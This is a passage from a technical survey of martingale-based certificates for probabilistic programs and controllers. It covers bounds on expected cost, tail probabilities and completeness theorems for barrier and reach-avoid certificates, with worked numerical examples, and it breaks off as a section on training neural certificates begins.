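A more cautious gambler stakes 1 coin every time, also on credit, and stops when the fortune reaches 2, which again happens with probability 1. The changes are now bounded, but the expected number of rounds is infinite. *Cost Analysis of Nondeterministic Probabilistic Programs* (Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) states the theorem with bounded changes as its only condition, and this gambler is a counterexample to that version. The paper's own results are unaffected, because they use a different version that it proves. That version allows the change at step n to be as large as a constant times a power of n, but requires the probability that τ exceeds n to shrink exponentially. The probability that a run is still under way then shrinks faster than its value can grow. The doubling gambler meets the condition on τ but not the one on changes, because the stakes grow exponentially.

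### From running time to total cost

The previous section showed that a ranking supermartingale V bounds the expected running time by V(s)/ε, where ε is its smallest expected fall per step. Optional stopping gives a slightly more general result. Before the target is reached, V(xₜ) + εt is a supermartingale. Stop it at the arrival time T or at time n, whichever is earlier, so that the theorem's first condition holds. If V never goes below some number K, then

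K + ε·E[min(T, n)] ≤ V(s).

As n grows, this becomes E[T] ≤ (V(s) − K)/ε. The lower limit K may be negative.

*Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs through Positivstellensatz's* (2016) applies this bound to a gambler who bets 1 coin a round until the fortune drops below 1 or exceeds 10. In every round an opponent chooses between a fair game and one that the gambler loses with probability 0.51. A quadratic V bounds the expected running time from a fortune of x by 5(x − 1)(10 − x) + 51 program steps. From 5 coins the bound is 151 steps, and the longest expected running time the opponent can force is about 120. No linear V works, because the fair game leaves the average fortune unchanged.

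Running time is a total cost in which each step costs 1. For a general cost, let c(x) be the expected cost of the next step from state x. Wang and colleagues call h a cost supermartingale if

h(x) ≥ c(x) + E[h(x′) | x] at every state where the run has not ended,

and a cost submartingale if the inequality holds in the other direction. They require h to be 0 where runs end. Zhi and colleagues, who apply the rule to rewards, let h take any values between two numbers K and K′ there.

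To see what h bounds, add the cost paid so far to h(xₜ). For a cost supermartingale the sum is a supermartingale. At the end of the run it equals the total cost plus h(x_T), and optional stopping gives

E[total cost] ≤ h(s) − E[h(x_T)] ≤ h(s) − K.

For a cost submartingale the same argument gives a lower bound of h(s) − K′.

In the running example, let every step cost 1 and let h(i) = 5i. The error falls by 0.2 per step on average, so h falls by exactly 1, and h is both a cost supermartingale and a cost submartingale. It is 0 at the target and 50 at the unsafe state. The upper bound on the expected running time is therefore 15 − 0 = 15 steps. The lower bound is 15 − 50 = −35, which is useless because it treats every run as if it ended at the unsafe state. The exact value is

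15 − 50 × 0.0419 = 12.9,

where 0.0419 is the probability of ending there.

A barrier function can repair the lower bound. The function 1.5ˣ/1.5¹⁰ shows that the error reaches 10 with probability at most 0.059. The expected value of h(x_T) is therefore at most 2.93, so the expected running time is at least 12.07 steps. If each step earns a reward of −1, the expected total reward is between −15 and −12.07.

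Alternatively, one can look for a function that is 0 at both ends. The function

h(i) = 5i − 50(1.5ⁱ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1)

satisfies the one-step condition with equality and gives 12.9 exactly. It contains an exponential term, so a search restricted to polynomials cannot find it. The quadratic i(10 − i)/2.6 is also 0 at both ends, but as a cost submartingale it proves only that the expected time is at least 8.1 steps.

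Wang and colleagues fix the degree of a polynomial and use linear programming to find coefficients that satisfy the conditions. One program they analyze moves a whole number x up by 1 with probability ¼ and down by 1 with probability ¾, until x reaches 0. After each move, it incurs a cost of x with probability ⅔ and −x with probability ⅓. Although the cost of a step can have either sign and has no upper limit, the function (x² + x)/3 meets both one-step conditions and is 0 at the end. It is therefore the exact expected cost, which is about 3,367 when x starts at 100.

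Another example is a Bitcoin miner who pays 1 unit for electricity in each round and solves a puzzle worth 5,000 units with probability 0.0005. When the miner solves it, there is a 99% chance that nobody else has, and the miner collects the reward. Otherwise, an opponent decides who collects it. In the worst case, the opponent never chooses the miner, whose expected income is then 2.475 units per round before electricity. If the miner has money for x rounds of electricity, the exact worst-case expected cost is h(x) = −1.475x, so the expected profit is at least 1.475x. Rewards and costs cancel within h, which earlier methods that required non-negative costs could not represent.

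If all costs and h are non-negative, the upper bound needs neither optional stopping nor any limit on how fast the state changes. The expected cost of the first n steps plus the expected value of h after them is at most h(s). The second term is non-negative, so letting n go to infinity shows that the expected total cost is at most h(s). Wang and colleagues use this for two competing species whose populations grow or shrink by 10% at each step, so the changes get larger as the populations do. The argument gives no lower bound, because it drops the expected value of h without showing that this value is small.

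### Lower bounds on unbounded systems

The dropped term can be large. Kura, Unno and Tsukada (2025), in *Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points*, consider a random walk that falls by 1 with probability ⅔ and rises by 1 with probability ⅓ until it reaches 0. From x, it takes 3x steps on average. The function 3x + 2ˣ − 1 passes the same one-step test because it is 0 at x = 0 and everywhere else equals 1 plus its expected next value. At x = 10, it would give a lower bound of 1,053 steps, but the true expectation is 30.

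This walk ends with probability 1 and in finite expected time, so these two properties are not enough to justify a lower bound. The average of 2ˣ − 1 over all runs never falls, because the few runs far from 0 have very large values.

Their new rule excludes such functions with the help of two others. The first, U, is a cost supermartingale and so an upper bound on the expected cost. The second, R, is finite, non-negative and satisfies

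R(x) ≥ U(x) + E[R(x′) | x].

In other words, R is a cost supermartingale for a system in which each visit to x costs U(x). The expected sum of U over a whole run is therefore finite, so the expected value of U at step n, counting finished runs as 0, must tend to 0 as n grows. The same is true of any non-negative cost submartingale that is at most U, so it is a valid lower bound. For the walk above, U(x) = 3x and R(x) = 4.5x² + 13.5x meet the conditions and prove that 3x is exact. No suitable R exists for U(x) = 3x + 2ˣ − 1.

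The rule also covers systems that may run forever. If the walk instead rises with probability ⅔, it reaches 0 from 1 with probability ½ and otherwise drifts to infinity. With a reward of 1 for reaching 0 and U(x) = 2⁻ˣ, the rule proves a lower bound of exactly ½. The discounted bounds of the previous section approach ½ but do not reach it. The paper's software cannot find this proof automatically because it cannot yet search for exponential functions.

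### How likely is a long run?

Runs that average 15 steps can still include an occasional run of 10,000. By Markov's inequality, if the average is at most 15 steps, the probability that a run lasts n steps or more is at most 15/n. In the running example, this bound is 0.15 at n = 100 and 0.075 at n = 200.

This bound falls slowly because it uses only the average. If each step can change V by only a limited amount, a long run requires many unlucky steps, which is exponentially unlikely. *Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* (2015) uses this to bound running time. Suppose that V is a ranking supermartingale that falls by at least ε per step on average, and that every change in V lies in an interval [a, b] containing −ε.

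1. Let Yₜ = V(xₜ) + εt until the run ends, and keep Y constant afterwards. Y is a supermartingale, and each change lies in an interval of length b − a.

2. If the run is still going after n steps, then V is at least 0 and Yₙ is at least εn. Y has therefore risen by at least λ = εn − V(s), although on average it does not rise at all.

3. A lemma by Wassily Hoeffding limits how much a single change can contribute. If a random change averages at most 0 and lies in an interval of length b − a, then E[exp(θ·change)] ≤ exp(θ²(b − a)²/8) for every θ > 0. Over n steps these factors multiply.

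4. Markov's inequality, applied to exp(θ(Yₙ − Y₀)), bounds the probability of a rise of λ by exp(−θλ + nθ²(b − a)²/8). The best choice is θ = 4λ/(n(b − a)²).

The result, for every n with εn > V(s), is

P(T > n) ≤ exp(−2(εn − V(s))²/(n(b − a)²)).

This is the Azuma–Hoeffding bound, which has two versions. Azuma's version assumes that each change in Y has size at most c, so it lies between −c and c. Hoeffding's version uses the actual interval and is tighter if that interval is not symmetric about zero.

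In the running example V(x) = x, so ε = 0.2, V(s) = 3, and V changes by −1 or 1 at each step. The bound is 0.236 at n = 100 and 0.033 at n = 200. Markov's inequality gives a better bound at 100 steps but a worse one at 200, with the crossover at about 140. Y changes by −0.8 or 1.2, so Azuma's version needs c = 1.2 and gives weaker bounds of 0.37 at n = 100 and 0.093 at n = 200.

All of these bounds are far from the true probabilities. A run lasts more than 100 steps with probability about 0.0007 and more than 200 steps with probability less than one in a million.

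### Higher moments

The k-th moment of the running time T is the expected value of Tᵏ. Applying Markov's inequality to Tᵏ instead of T gives P(T ≥ n) ≤ E[Tᵏ]/nᵏ, which falls faster as n grows for k > 1.

Kura, Urabe and Hasuo (2018), in *Tail Probabilities for Randomized Program Runtimes via Martingales for Higher Moments*, extend ranking supermartingales to these moments. When a run that will take T more steps is preceded by one extra step, the square of its length becomes

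(T + 1)² = T² + 2T + 1.

The second moment before the step therefore depends on both the first and the second moment after it, and a certificate needs a pair of non-negative functions. Until the run ends, they must satisfy

V₁(x) ≥ 1 + E[V₁(x′) | x]

V₂(x) ≥ 1 + 2E[V₁(x′) | x] + E[V₂(x′) | x].

Then E[T] ≤ V₁(s) and E[T²] ≤ V₂(s). Higher moments add more functions, with coefficients from the binomial expansion of (T + 1)ᵏ.

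For the running example, V₁(i) = 5i and V₂(i) = 25i² + 120i satisfy both conditions. At the starting error of 3 they give E[T²] ≤ 585, so the probability of a run longer than 100 steps is at most 0.059. The third moment is at most 46,215, which lowers the bound on that probability to 0.046. At 200 steps the third-moment bound is 0.006, well below the Azuma–Hoeffding bound of 0.033. For large enough n, any exponential bound is tighter than a moment bound, but the n required can be well beyond the range that matters to a designer.

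The method does not require bounded changes. This matters for systems with Gaussian disturbances, where one step may be arbitrarily large, and for programs whose tails shrink only as a power of n, where no exponential bound can hold. If we know only upper limits u₁, …, u_K on the first K moments of the running time T, the smallest of 1 and the ratios uₖ/nᵏ is the best possible bound on P(T ≥ n), because a running time that equals n with that probability, and 0 otherwise, satisfies all the limits.

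One program in the paper's experiments models a shopper who buys cereal boxes until she has all four types of coupon. The first moment gives an upper bound of 0.680 on the probability that the program runs for 100 steps or more, and the fifth moment gives 0.105. Each search for a certificate took less than 0.2 seconds with linear functions and up to six minutes with quadratic and cubic ones. With quadratic and cubic functions, the numerical solver also sometimes reported that no certificate existed in cases where a hand calculation found one.

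Another program starts at 200 million and needs about five billion steps on average, too many to simulate repeatedly. The software took less than 0.02 seconds to prove that the program runs for 100 billion steps or more with probability at most 0.05.

### Variance and exponential certificates

The Azuma–Hoeffding bound treats each step as if it could be as variable as its range allows. Bernstein's inequality, which the 2015 paper also adapts to supermartingales, uses the variance. If each step has variance at most σ² and exceeds its own average by at most M, the probability of a rise of λ within n steps is at most

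exp(−λ²/(2nσ² + 2Mλ/3)).

This helps little in the running example, where each step moves the error by a full unit. The variance is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, and the bound at 100 steps is 0.245, slightly worse than the Azuma–Hoeffding bound of 0.236. But suppose the controller is idle nine times out of ten, so that the error falls with probability 0.06, rises with probability 0.04 and otherwise stays put. The Azuma–Hoeffding bound on the probability that a run is still under way after 1,000 steps is then 0.87. Bernstein's inequality gives 0.25 because the idle steps lower the variance.

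*Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* applies Bernstein's inequality only to programs that add random amounts to their variables regardless of their current values, which makes the variance easy to compute. The more flexible Freedman's inequality replaces nσ² with a limit v on the sum of the variances along the run, and bounds the probability that the process rises by λ while that sum is at most v. This gives a tighter bound for systems that are noisy in only a few states and seldom visit them, but one must also bound the probability that the sum exceeds v.

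Each of these inequalities replaces the average of an exponential function with a convenient upper limit. A certificate can instead use the exponential directly. Suppose that W is non-negative, is at least 1 until the run ends, and satisfies

E[W(x′) | x] ≤ κW(x) until the run ends, for some κ < 1.

The expected value of W, with finished runs counted as zero, is then multiplied by at most κ at every step. Since W is at least 1 on every unfinished run, P(T > n) ≤ κⁿW(s). The process W(xₜ)/κᵗ is an exponential supermartingale.

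In the running example, W(x) = 1.5^((x−1)/2) has κ = 0.9798 and gives the bound 1.5 × 0.9798ⁿ. This is only slightly better than Azuma–Hoeffding, because this W does not reflect that runs also end at 10. We can instead multiply 1.5^(x/2) by sin(πx/10), which is 0 at both 0 and 10, and rescale the product to be at least 1 in between. The resulting W has κ = 0.9318 and W(3) = 3.93, so the bound at 100 steps is 0.0034, about five times the true probability.

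| Bound on the probability that a run of the example lasts more than n steps | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| First moment (Markov) | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Second moment | 0.059 | 0.015 |
| Third moment | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| Azuma | 0.37 | 0.093 |
| Hoeffding | 0.236 | 0.033 |
| Exponential, W(x) = 1.5^((x−1)/2) | 0.195 | 0.025 |
| Exponential with the sine factor | 0.0034 | 0.000003 |
| True probability | 0.0007 | 0.0000006 |

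Most of the looseness in this example therefore comes from the choice of certificate. The sine factor was easy to find because the system is a simple random walk between two ends. For a learned controller, a computer would have to search for W and then check a condition that is very sensitive to small errors in κ, because the bound raises κ to the power n.

### Tails of total reward

Total reward can be unusually large for two reasons. The run may last unusually long, or the rewards in a run of ordinary length may be unusually high. For any number of steps n, the probability that the total reward reaches c is therefore at most

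P(T > n) + P(reward reaches c and T ≤ n).

The methods above bound the first term. For the second, take a function h that satisfies the cost supermartingale condition with rewards in place of costs and is at least K where runs end. If the run ends within n steps with a reward of c or more, then h plus the reward collected so far has risen by at least c + K − h(s). If each change in that sum lies in an interval of length w, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the second term by

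exp(−2(c + K − h(s))²/(nw²)) for c > h(s) − K.

Zhi and colleagues combine the same two ingredients in their proof and write the result as α + β·exp(−γc²). For a fixed n, the first term does not depend on c, so a good bound for a larger c needs a larger n. But a larger n also weakens the second term, so the best n balances the two.

Suppose that each step in the running example uses 0 or 2 units of energy with equal probability, independently of the error's motion. With h(x) = 5x, expected use is at most 15 units, so by Markov's inequality the probability that a run uses 150 units or more is at most 0.10. In each step, the change in h plus the energy used ranges from −5 to 7, so w = 12. Even with the second-moment bound for long runs and the best n, which is 86, the split gives 0.13, a weaker bound than Markov's.

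h combines uncertainty about the length of the run with uncertainty about energy per step, but the first term already accounts for the length. It is better to track only how far energy use departs from its average of 1 unit per step. These departures are −1 or 1, so w = 2. A run of at most n steps can use 150 units only if the departures add up to at least 150 − n, which has probability at most exp(−(150 − n)²/(2n)). At n = 113 the two terms are 0.046 and 0.002, for a total of 0.048. With the sine-based certificate for long runs, the total falls to 0.0022 at n = 108.

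Some controllers run continuously, and then the number of steps is simply the period one cares about. Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024), in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, treat this case for systems with finitely many states and actions. For a fixed policy, they use the long-run average reward J and a function V that solve

J + V(x) = r(x) + E[V(x′) | x],

where r(x) is the reward in state x. V measures how much a good or bad starting state changes the total in the long run. Adding this equation up over T steps gives

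total reward = TJ + V(x₀) − V(x_T) + the sum of the surprises,

where the surprise at each step is the difference between V(x′) and its expected value. The surprises average 0 whatever has happened before, so their running sum is a martingale. If no surprise is larger than M and the values of V span a range of H, Azuma's inequality shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the total reward is within M√(2T·ln(2/δ)) + H of TJ.

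The repairable machine from the previous section, which breaks down with probability 0.1 and is repaired with probability 0.8, shows how wide this range is. Suppose the machine earns 1 for each step it works. It works 8/9 of the time in the long run, so it earns about 889 over 1,000 steps. Solving the equation for V gives M = 1 and H = 1.11, and the theorem guarantees a total within 87 of 889 with probability at least 95%. Actually, 95% of runs fall within about 22 of 889. Bernstein's inequality, with the larger of the two states' variances, narrows the guarantee to within 41.

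## Theorems on how tight the bounds can be

A valid certificate can give a bound far above the true probability of failure. In the running example, the linear certificate x/10 gives an upper bound of 0.3, but the true probability is 0.042. Converse theorems state when a better certificate must exist, so they show whether a loose bound comes from the proof rule or only from the chosen function.

### The smallest barrier function

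Let p(s) be the probability that a run from state s ever fails. p equals 1 on unsafe states, and at every other state it equals its expected value at the next state. It is also never negative, so it meets all three barrier conditions. Every barrier function is at least p at every state, so p is the smallest barrier function.

A system fails from state s with probability at most δ if and only if some barrier function B has B(s) ≤ δ. Xue (2024) proves this in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*. The proof starts from the Bellman equation for the failure probability p, which ties p at one state to its expected value at the next, and relaxes it into inequalities. It doesn't need continuous dynamics, a bounded set of states or runs that end. It also covers any set of initial states, because the same barrier function, p, is the smallest at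 all of them.

In the running example, the exponential certificate B(i) = 1.5^(i−10) from the previous section bounds the probability of failure by 0.0585. Subtracting its value at the target and rescaling gives

p(i) = (1.5ⁱ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1),

which is exact. At the starting error of 3 it equals 0.0419.

We can account for the whole difference between these bounds by following B until the run ends. Its starting value equals its average final value plus its average total decrease. The linear certificate decreases by 0.02 per step, and a run lasts 12.9 steps on average, so the total decrease is 0.258, which is the gap between 0.3 and 0.042. The exponential certificate does not decrease on average, but it equals 0.0173 at the target, where 95.8% of runs end, and this adds 0.0166 to the bound.

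Finding p is still hard. For a pendulum under a neural network policy, p has no formula, and computing it would mean solving the original problem. The theorem does guarantee that if the system is safe enough, a barrier function exists, even when a search fails to find one.

### Certifying that the system succeeds

Reach-avoid properties call for a lower bound on the probability of success. Xue's conditions for a function v and a threshold probability ρ are

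- v(x) ≥ ρ at the initial state
- v(x) ≤ E[v(x′) | x] at every safe state outside the target
- v(x) ≤ 1 in the target
- v(x) ≤ 0 at every unsafe state

As with lower bounds on failure, these conditions alone prove nothing about a system that can run forever. Xue gives two ways to fix them.

One option is to assume that, with probability 1, every run eventually reaches the target or leaves the safe set. This holds, for example, when the safe set is bounded and Gaussian noise is added to the state at every step. Under this assumption, a bounded v that meets the conditions exists if and only if the probability of success is at least ρ, so the rule is exact, as it is for safety.

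The other repair drops that assumption and adds a discount factor γ below 1, so that the second condition becomes v(x) ≤ γ·E[v(x′) | x]. The largest v that meets the new conditions is the discounted probability of success, in which a run that arrives after t steps counts as γᵗ. It lies below the true probability and approaches it as γ approaches 1. A certificate therefore exists for some γ whenever the true probability is strictly above ρ. If the true probability equals ρ and the run needs at least one step to arrive, no certificate exists for any γ below 1.

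| γ | Highest success probability that can be certified in the running example |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.852 |
| 0.999 | 0.946 |
| 0.9999 | 0.957 |
| True probability | 0.958 |

A designer who wants to certify 0.95 here needs γ above about 0.9993, which leaves little room for numerical error.

Xue also proves completeness for an older rule without γ, again assuming a strict gap. This rule keeps the four original conditions and adds a bounded function w with v(x) ≤ E[w(x′) | x] − w(x) at safe states outside the target. Summing this inequality along a run bounds the total contribution of unfinished runs, so they cannot keep the average of v high forever. In the proof, w is the discounted probability of success multiplied by at least γ/(1 − γ), which is 999 at γ = 0.999. The rule therefore avoids a γ close to 1 but may need a very large w.

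### One discount factor for a whole set of initial states

A controller must usually work from many initial states, and each may need its own γ. Consider a countdown that starts at a whole number n and reaches 0 after exactly n steps. It always succeeds, but its discounted success probability is γⁿ. To certify a success probability of 0.9, γ must be at least 0.9895 for n = 10 and at least 0.9999 for n = 1,000, and no γ below 1 works for all n.

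*Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue and Ong, 2026) proves that this cannot happen if the dynamics are continuous in the state, the safe and target sets are open (they exclude their boundaries), the initial set is closed and bounded, and the probability of success is strictly above ρ at every initial state. The proof has three steps.

1. Fix the sequence of disturbances and suppose that the run from x reaches the target safely at step k. Since the dynamics are continuous and the sets are open, runs from all states close enough to x also arrive safely by step k. A small shift of the initial state can therefore make γᵗ jump up but not down.

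2. Averaging over the disturbances preserves this property. If the discounted probability exceeds ρ at x, it also exceeds ρ at all initial states near x.

3. For each γ, the initial states where the discounted probability exceeds ρ thus form an open set. These sets grow as γ rises, and together they cover every initial state. A closed and bounded set that is covered by growing open sets lies entirely inside one of them, and the γ of that one works everywhere.

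The countdown violates the third assumption because its initial set is unbounded. The theorem proves that a common γ exists but gives no way to calculate it.

### From any function to a polynomial

So far, a certificate could be any function, including one with jumps. The discounted probability of success jumps in some systems. For example, if a ball rolls off a ridge without noise, an arbitrarily small shift in its starting position can send it left instead of right and change the probability from 0 to 1. Polynomials and standard neural networks are continuous, and no continuous function can closely approximate another function on both sides of a jump. A search limited to these functions might therefore miss every certificate.

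*Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) shows that continuous certificates are enough if the noise is sufficiently spread out. The theorem requires uniform absolute continuity, which means that the next state is very unlikely to fall in any given set of tiny volume, whatever the current state. This holds if the next state has a probability density with a fixed upper limit. The theorem also keeps the assumptions of the previous result, including the strict gap, and requires the safe set and the set of states reachable from it in one step to be bounded.

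The proof approximates a possibly discontinuous certificate from below by continuous functions. The approximation becomes uniformly close outside a set of tiny volume. The next state rarely lands in that set, so the expected next value barely changes, and the strict gap is larger than the remaining error. A polynomial can then approximate the continuous function closely enough to stay within the rest of the gap. Neural networks can also approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set, so the same step proves that a neural certificate exists.

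These assumptions exclude some ordinary control problems. Unbounded Gaussian noise violates the boundedness condition. A pendulum with noise acting only on its speed violates the condition on volume, because all its possible next states lie on a curve, which has zero area. A continuous certificate may still exist in such cases, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

### What completeness of the sum-of-squares procedure promises

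To verify a polynomial certificate, one has to prove that certain polynomials are non-negative on whole regions. A sum of squares of polynomials can never be negative. If a region consists of the points where g₁, …, gₖ are all non-negative, it is therefore enough to write a polynomial q as

q = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₖgₖ,

where every σ is a sum of squares. With the degrees and γ fixed, semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can search for the certificate and all the σ's together. A theorem by Mihai Putinar guarantees that such an expression exists if q is strictly positive on the region and one of the g's confines the region to a ball. The strict gap matters here too, because it makes the inequalities strict. A polynomial that is exactly zero somewhere in the region may have no such expression.

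Xue combines these results into a completeness theorem for systems with polynomial dynamics. If the assumptions hold, a designer who keeps raising the degrees and moving γ towards 1 will eventually find a certificate.

The theorem does not limit the degree, so it does not limit the running time either. If the search fails at degree 20, the property may be false, or a certificate of degree 22 may exist. The programs also grow quickly with the number of state variables. If the dynamics are quadratic and the certificate has degree 20, the one-step condition may have degree 40, and the solver then needs a matrix with one row for each coefficient of a polynomial of degree 20. That is 231 rows for two variables and 230,230 for six. Most neural network policies are not polynomials, so the theorem does not apply directly to the systems they control.

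In two tests with two state variables each, the certified bounds came close to simulation:

| Test | Highest threshold certified | Degree needed | Lowest simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.83 | 16 | 0.8445 |
| Second | 0.55 | 18 | 0.5815 |

The simulated figure is the lowest success rate among 10,000 initial states, each simulated 10,000 times. The lowest of these noisy estimates tends to be slightly below the true worst case, so the real gaps may be a little wider.

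Both certificates used γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.9, no degree up to 20 could certify a success probability of even 0.70 in the first test. A higher degree would not have helped, because a run in that test needs at least eight steps to reach the target, and the discounted probability of success is therefore at most 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

### Properties of infinite runs

Some specifications require more than reaching or avoiding a set. A robot may have to keep returning to its charger, or reset after every alarm. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. The properties it expresses belong to a wider class, the ω-regular properties, which a machine with finitely many memory states can check by reading an infinite run.

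Once we add this memory to the system's state, we can express every ω-regular property as a finite list of pairs of sets of states (A, B). For each pair, the run must visit A only finitely often or visit B infinitely often. This is called a Streett condition. For the alarm, the memory records whether an alarm is pending. A contains the states with a pending alarm and B contains all the others, so the condition fails only if an alarm stays pending forever.

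*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2026) compares the certificates that prove that such conditions hold with probability 1. Its generalised Streett supermartingale is a non-negative function that falls by at least 1 in expectation at states in A but not in B, may rise by any amount in B, and does not rise in expectation elsewhere. Kura and Unno prove that such a function exists whenever the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite.

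Earlier Streett supermartingales also restrict the function in B, which makes them weaker. Kura and Unno give the example of a program that counts down from 1, then from 2, then from 3, and so on forever. Each countdown ends, so the outer loop runs infinitely often. A certificate must start every countdown at a higher value than the last. The generalised rule allows this, but no earlier Streett supermartingale exists for the program.

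The most powerful kind of certificate in the hierarchy assigns each state a probability distribution instead of a number. One exists for every Markov process that satisfies an ω-regular property with probability 1, but such certificates are hard to construct automatically. The second most powerful kind combines several ordinary functions in order of priority, and Kura and Unno have a prototype that searches for it. Their algorithm is relatively complete, meaning it finds a certificate if one exists in the restricted form it searches.

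Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) obtain completeness with certificates whose values are ordinary numbers. They split a Streett condition into simpler tasks. One certificate bounds the probability that the run leaves a region I. For each pair of sets A and B in the condition, a second certificate shows that from a set J, the probability of returning to A is below some fixed number less than 1. A third shows that from anywhere in I, the run reaches B or J, or leaves I, with probability 1. If a run stays in I and keeps coming back to J, each visit to J gives it at least a fixed positive chance of never returning to A, so with probability 1 it visits A only finitely often.

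Their example is a casino that lends money. A gambler bets 1 dollar at a time on a fair coin while solvent, and on a slightly unfavourable one while in debt. If the chance of winning while in debt is 0.45, a gambler who is 1 dollar in debt becomes solvent again with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Each fall into debt therefore has an 18% chance of being permanent, so with probability 1 the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. Earlier certificates with ordinary numbers as values cannot prove this, because the expected time until a solvent gambler falls into debt is infinite. The new rule needs only a function that does not rise on average and has a sufficient chance of falling at each step. The gambler's fortune plus 1 is such a function, with a ½ chance of falling.

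For systems with countably many states, Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues prove that a certificate exists whenever the property holds with probability 1. If the probability is lower, their certificates can give bounds as close to it as desired. The split also works for continuous states, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, but a complete certificate for reaching a set with probability 1 is still missing there. They also leave open how to find the certificates automatically and how to treat systems whose policy is not yet fixed.

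### Value functions as certificates

If a system receives a reward of 1 at its first failure and 0 otherwise, its expected total reward is the probability of failure. Reinforcement learning routinely estimates expected rewards, so it may also be able to supply certificates. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and colleagues prove a result of this kind for Streett conditions.

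For a pair (A, B), the reward is 1 at every step that the system spends in B, or in a state from which it will never visit A or B again. Let U be the set of all these states. Elsewhere the reward is 0. If V is the policy's value function with discount factor γ, the certificate is

W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(x).

The first term is the highest possible value, so W is never negative. Outside U, each step brings the reward closer on average, so V rises and W falls.

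In the running example, if A is the set of errors from 1 to 9 and B is empty, the property is that the run ends. W is then the expected number of steps until the end, with later steps counting for less. From the starting error, W is 11.5 at γ = 0.99 and approaches the true average of 12.9 as γ approaches 1. The value function here gives a ranking supermartingale.

The theorem assumes that the policy satisfies the property with probability 1, and that the expected time to reach U is at most H from every state in A outside B. The casino example violates the second assumption. The proof guarantees that W falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step in A outside B. At γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.0037 for H = 100 but only 0.0000004 for H = 1,000, while W can be as large as 100. If the actual fall is close to that small figure, ordinary errors in a learned value function would hide it.

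This reward also requires knowing the states from which the run will never visit A or B again, which is often part of what one wants to prove. Abate and colleagues define a second reward that depends only on the specification. They tested both on finite grid worlds, where they calculated the value functions by solving the Bellman equations instead of learning them from experience. They then checked the certificate conditions and confirmed the probabilities with PRISM, a program that analyses finite probabilistic systems. The tests support the theorem, but they don't show whether a value function learned on a continuous system would pass the check.

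### Where slack enters in practice

A certified bound can be loose because of the inequality behind it, the family of functions searched, the use of one certificate for all initial states, or the numerical check.

Some inequalities, such as the rule that adds a constant c for each step, can be loose whatever function one chooses. The converse theorems show that the barrier conditions and Xue's reach-avoid conditions do not have this problem. The bound from a reach-avoid supermartingale is always slightly loose, because the supermartingale must fall by some ε at every step, but ε can be very small.

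Restricting the family of functions usually loosens the bound more. In the running example, the best linear function gives a bound of 0.3, the best quadratic 0.138 and the best cubic 0.067. A polynomial of degree 10 can match any function on the eleven states, so it gives the exact value, 0.042. Xue's polynomial theorem guarantees that the gap between the bound and the exact value goes to zero as the degree rises, but it gives no rate.

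A designer can also enlarge the family by relaxing the conditions. In *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification*, Takisaka, Qing and Zhang (2026) let a certificate become negative in places, because a simple function like x may work where the non-negative version, the larger of x + 1 and 0, is not a polynomial. Without further restrictions, this can lead to false proofs. In their example, a program stops with probability ¼ in the first round, ⅛ in the second, and so on, so it stops with probability ½ at most. If it stops in the first round, x drops from 0 to −4, if in the second, to −8, and so on. On average x falls by 1 per round, which by the relaxed rule would wrongly show that the program always stops. Takisaka and colleagues prove that such cases cannot arise for polynomial certificates in a broad class of programs, including those whose random draws have bounded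 size. On 170 synthetic programs, the relaxed rule raised the share verified by 20.0 to 23.5 percentage points.

Within a restricted family, using one certificate for all initial states can loosen the bounds further. The cubic that gives the best bound for a starting error of 8, 0.522, gives 0.087 for a starting error of 3, but another cubic gives a tighter bound of 0.067 for that error. Without a restriction on the family, this loss disappears for safety, and Xue and Ong's theorem shows that, under its assumptions, the loss can be made as small as desired for reach-avoid properties.

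The exact function p meets the one-step condition with equality, so it fails any check that requires a safety margin. If the check requires the certificate's expected value to fall by at least m per step until the run ends, the best possible bound is the true probability plus m times the expected running time. In the running example, a margin of 0.001 raises the bound from 0.042 to 0.055. If runs lasted 1,000 steps on average, the same margin would raise the bound to at least 1, making it useless. The strict gap in the converse theorems allows some margin, but the theorems do not establish how large it can be. Checking a neural certificate on a grid of states requires its own margin.

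The converse theorems by Xue, by Xue and Ong, and by Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues do not cover tail bounds. For running time, the argument about the smallest certificate still works if the certificate has a separate function for each number of steps left. Let qₙ(x) be the probability that a run from x is still under way after n steps. Before the run ends, q₀ is 1 and qₙ₊₁(x) = E[qₙ(x′) | x]. Any family of functions that starts at or above q₀ and satisfies this recursion with ≥ in place of = stays at or above qₙ, so the exact probabilities are again the smallest certificate.

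A single exponential certificate can at least match the rate at which the true probability shrinks in the long run. The previous section's certificate with the sine factor does this, so its κ is the smallest possible. The general inequalities may not match the rate for an individual system, because the moment bound uses only the moments and Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each step.

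## How neural certificates are trained and checked

The converse theorems show when a certificate exists, but not how to find one. When a neural network policy controls a pendulum or a drone, researchers therefore train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Training can only make the conditions hold at the states it samples, so a separate program must then prove that they hold at every other state.

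### The learner–verifier loop

The method of Žikelić and colleagues alternates between two programs. A learner adjusts the networks, and a verifier tries to prove that the result is a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM). The verifier sends the learner any states where the proof fails.

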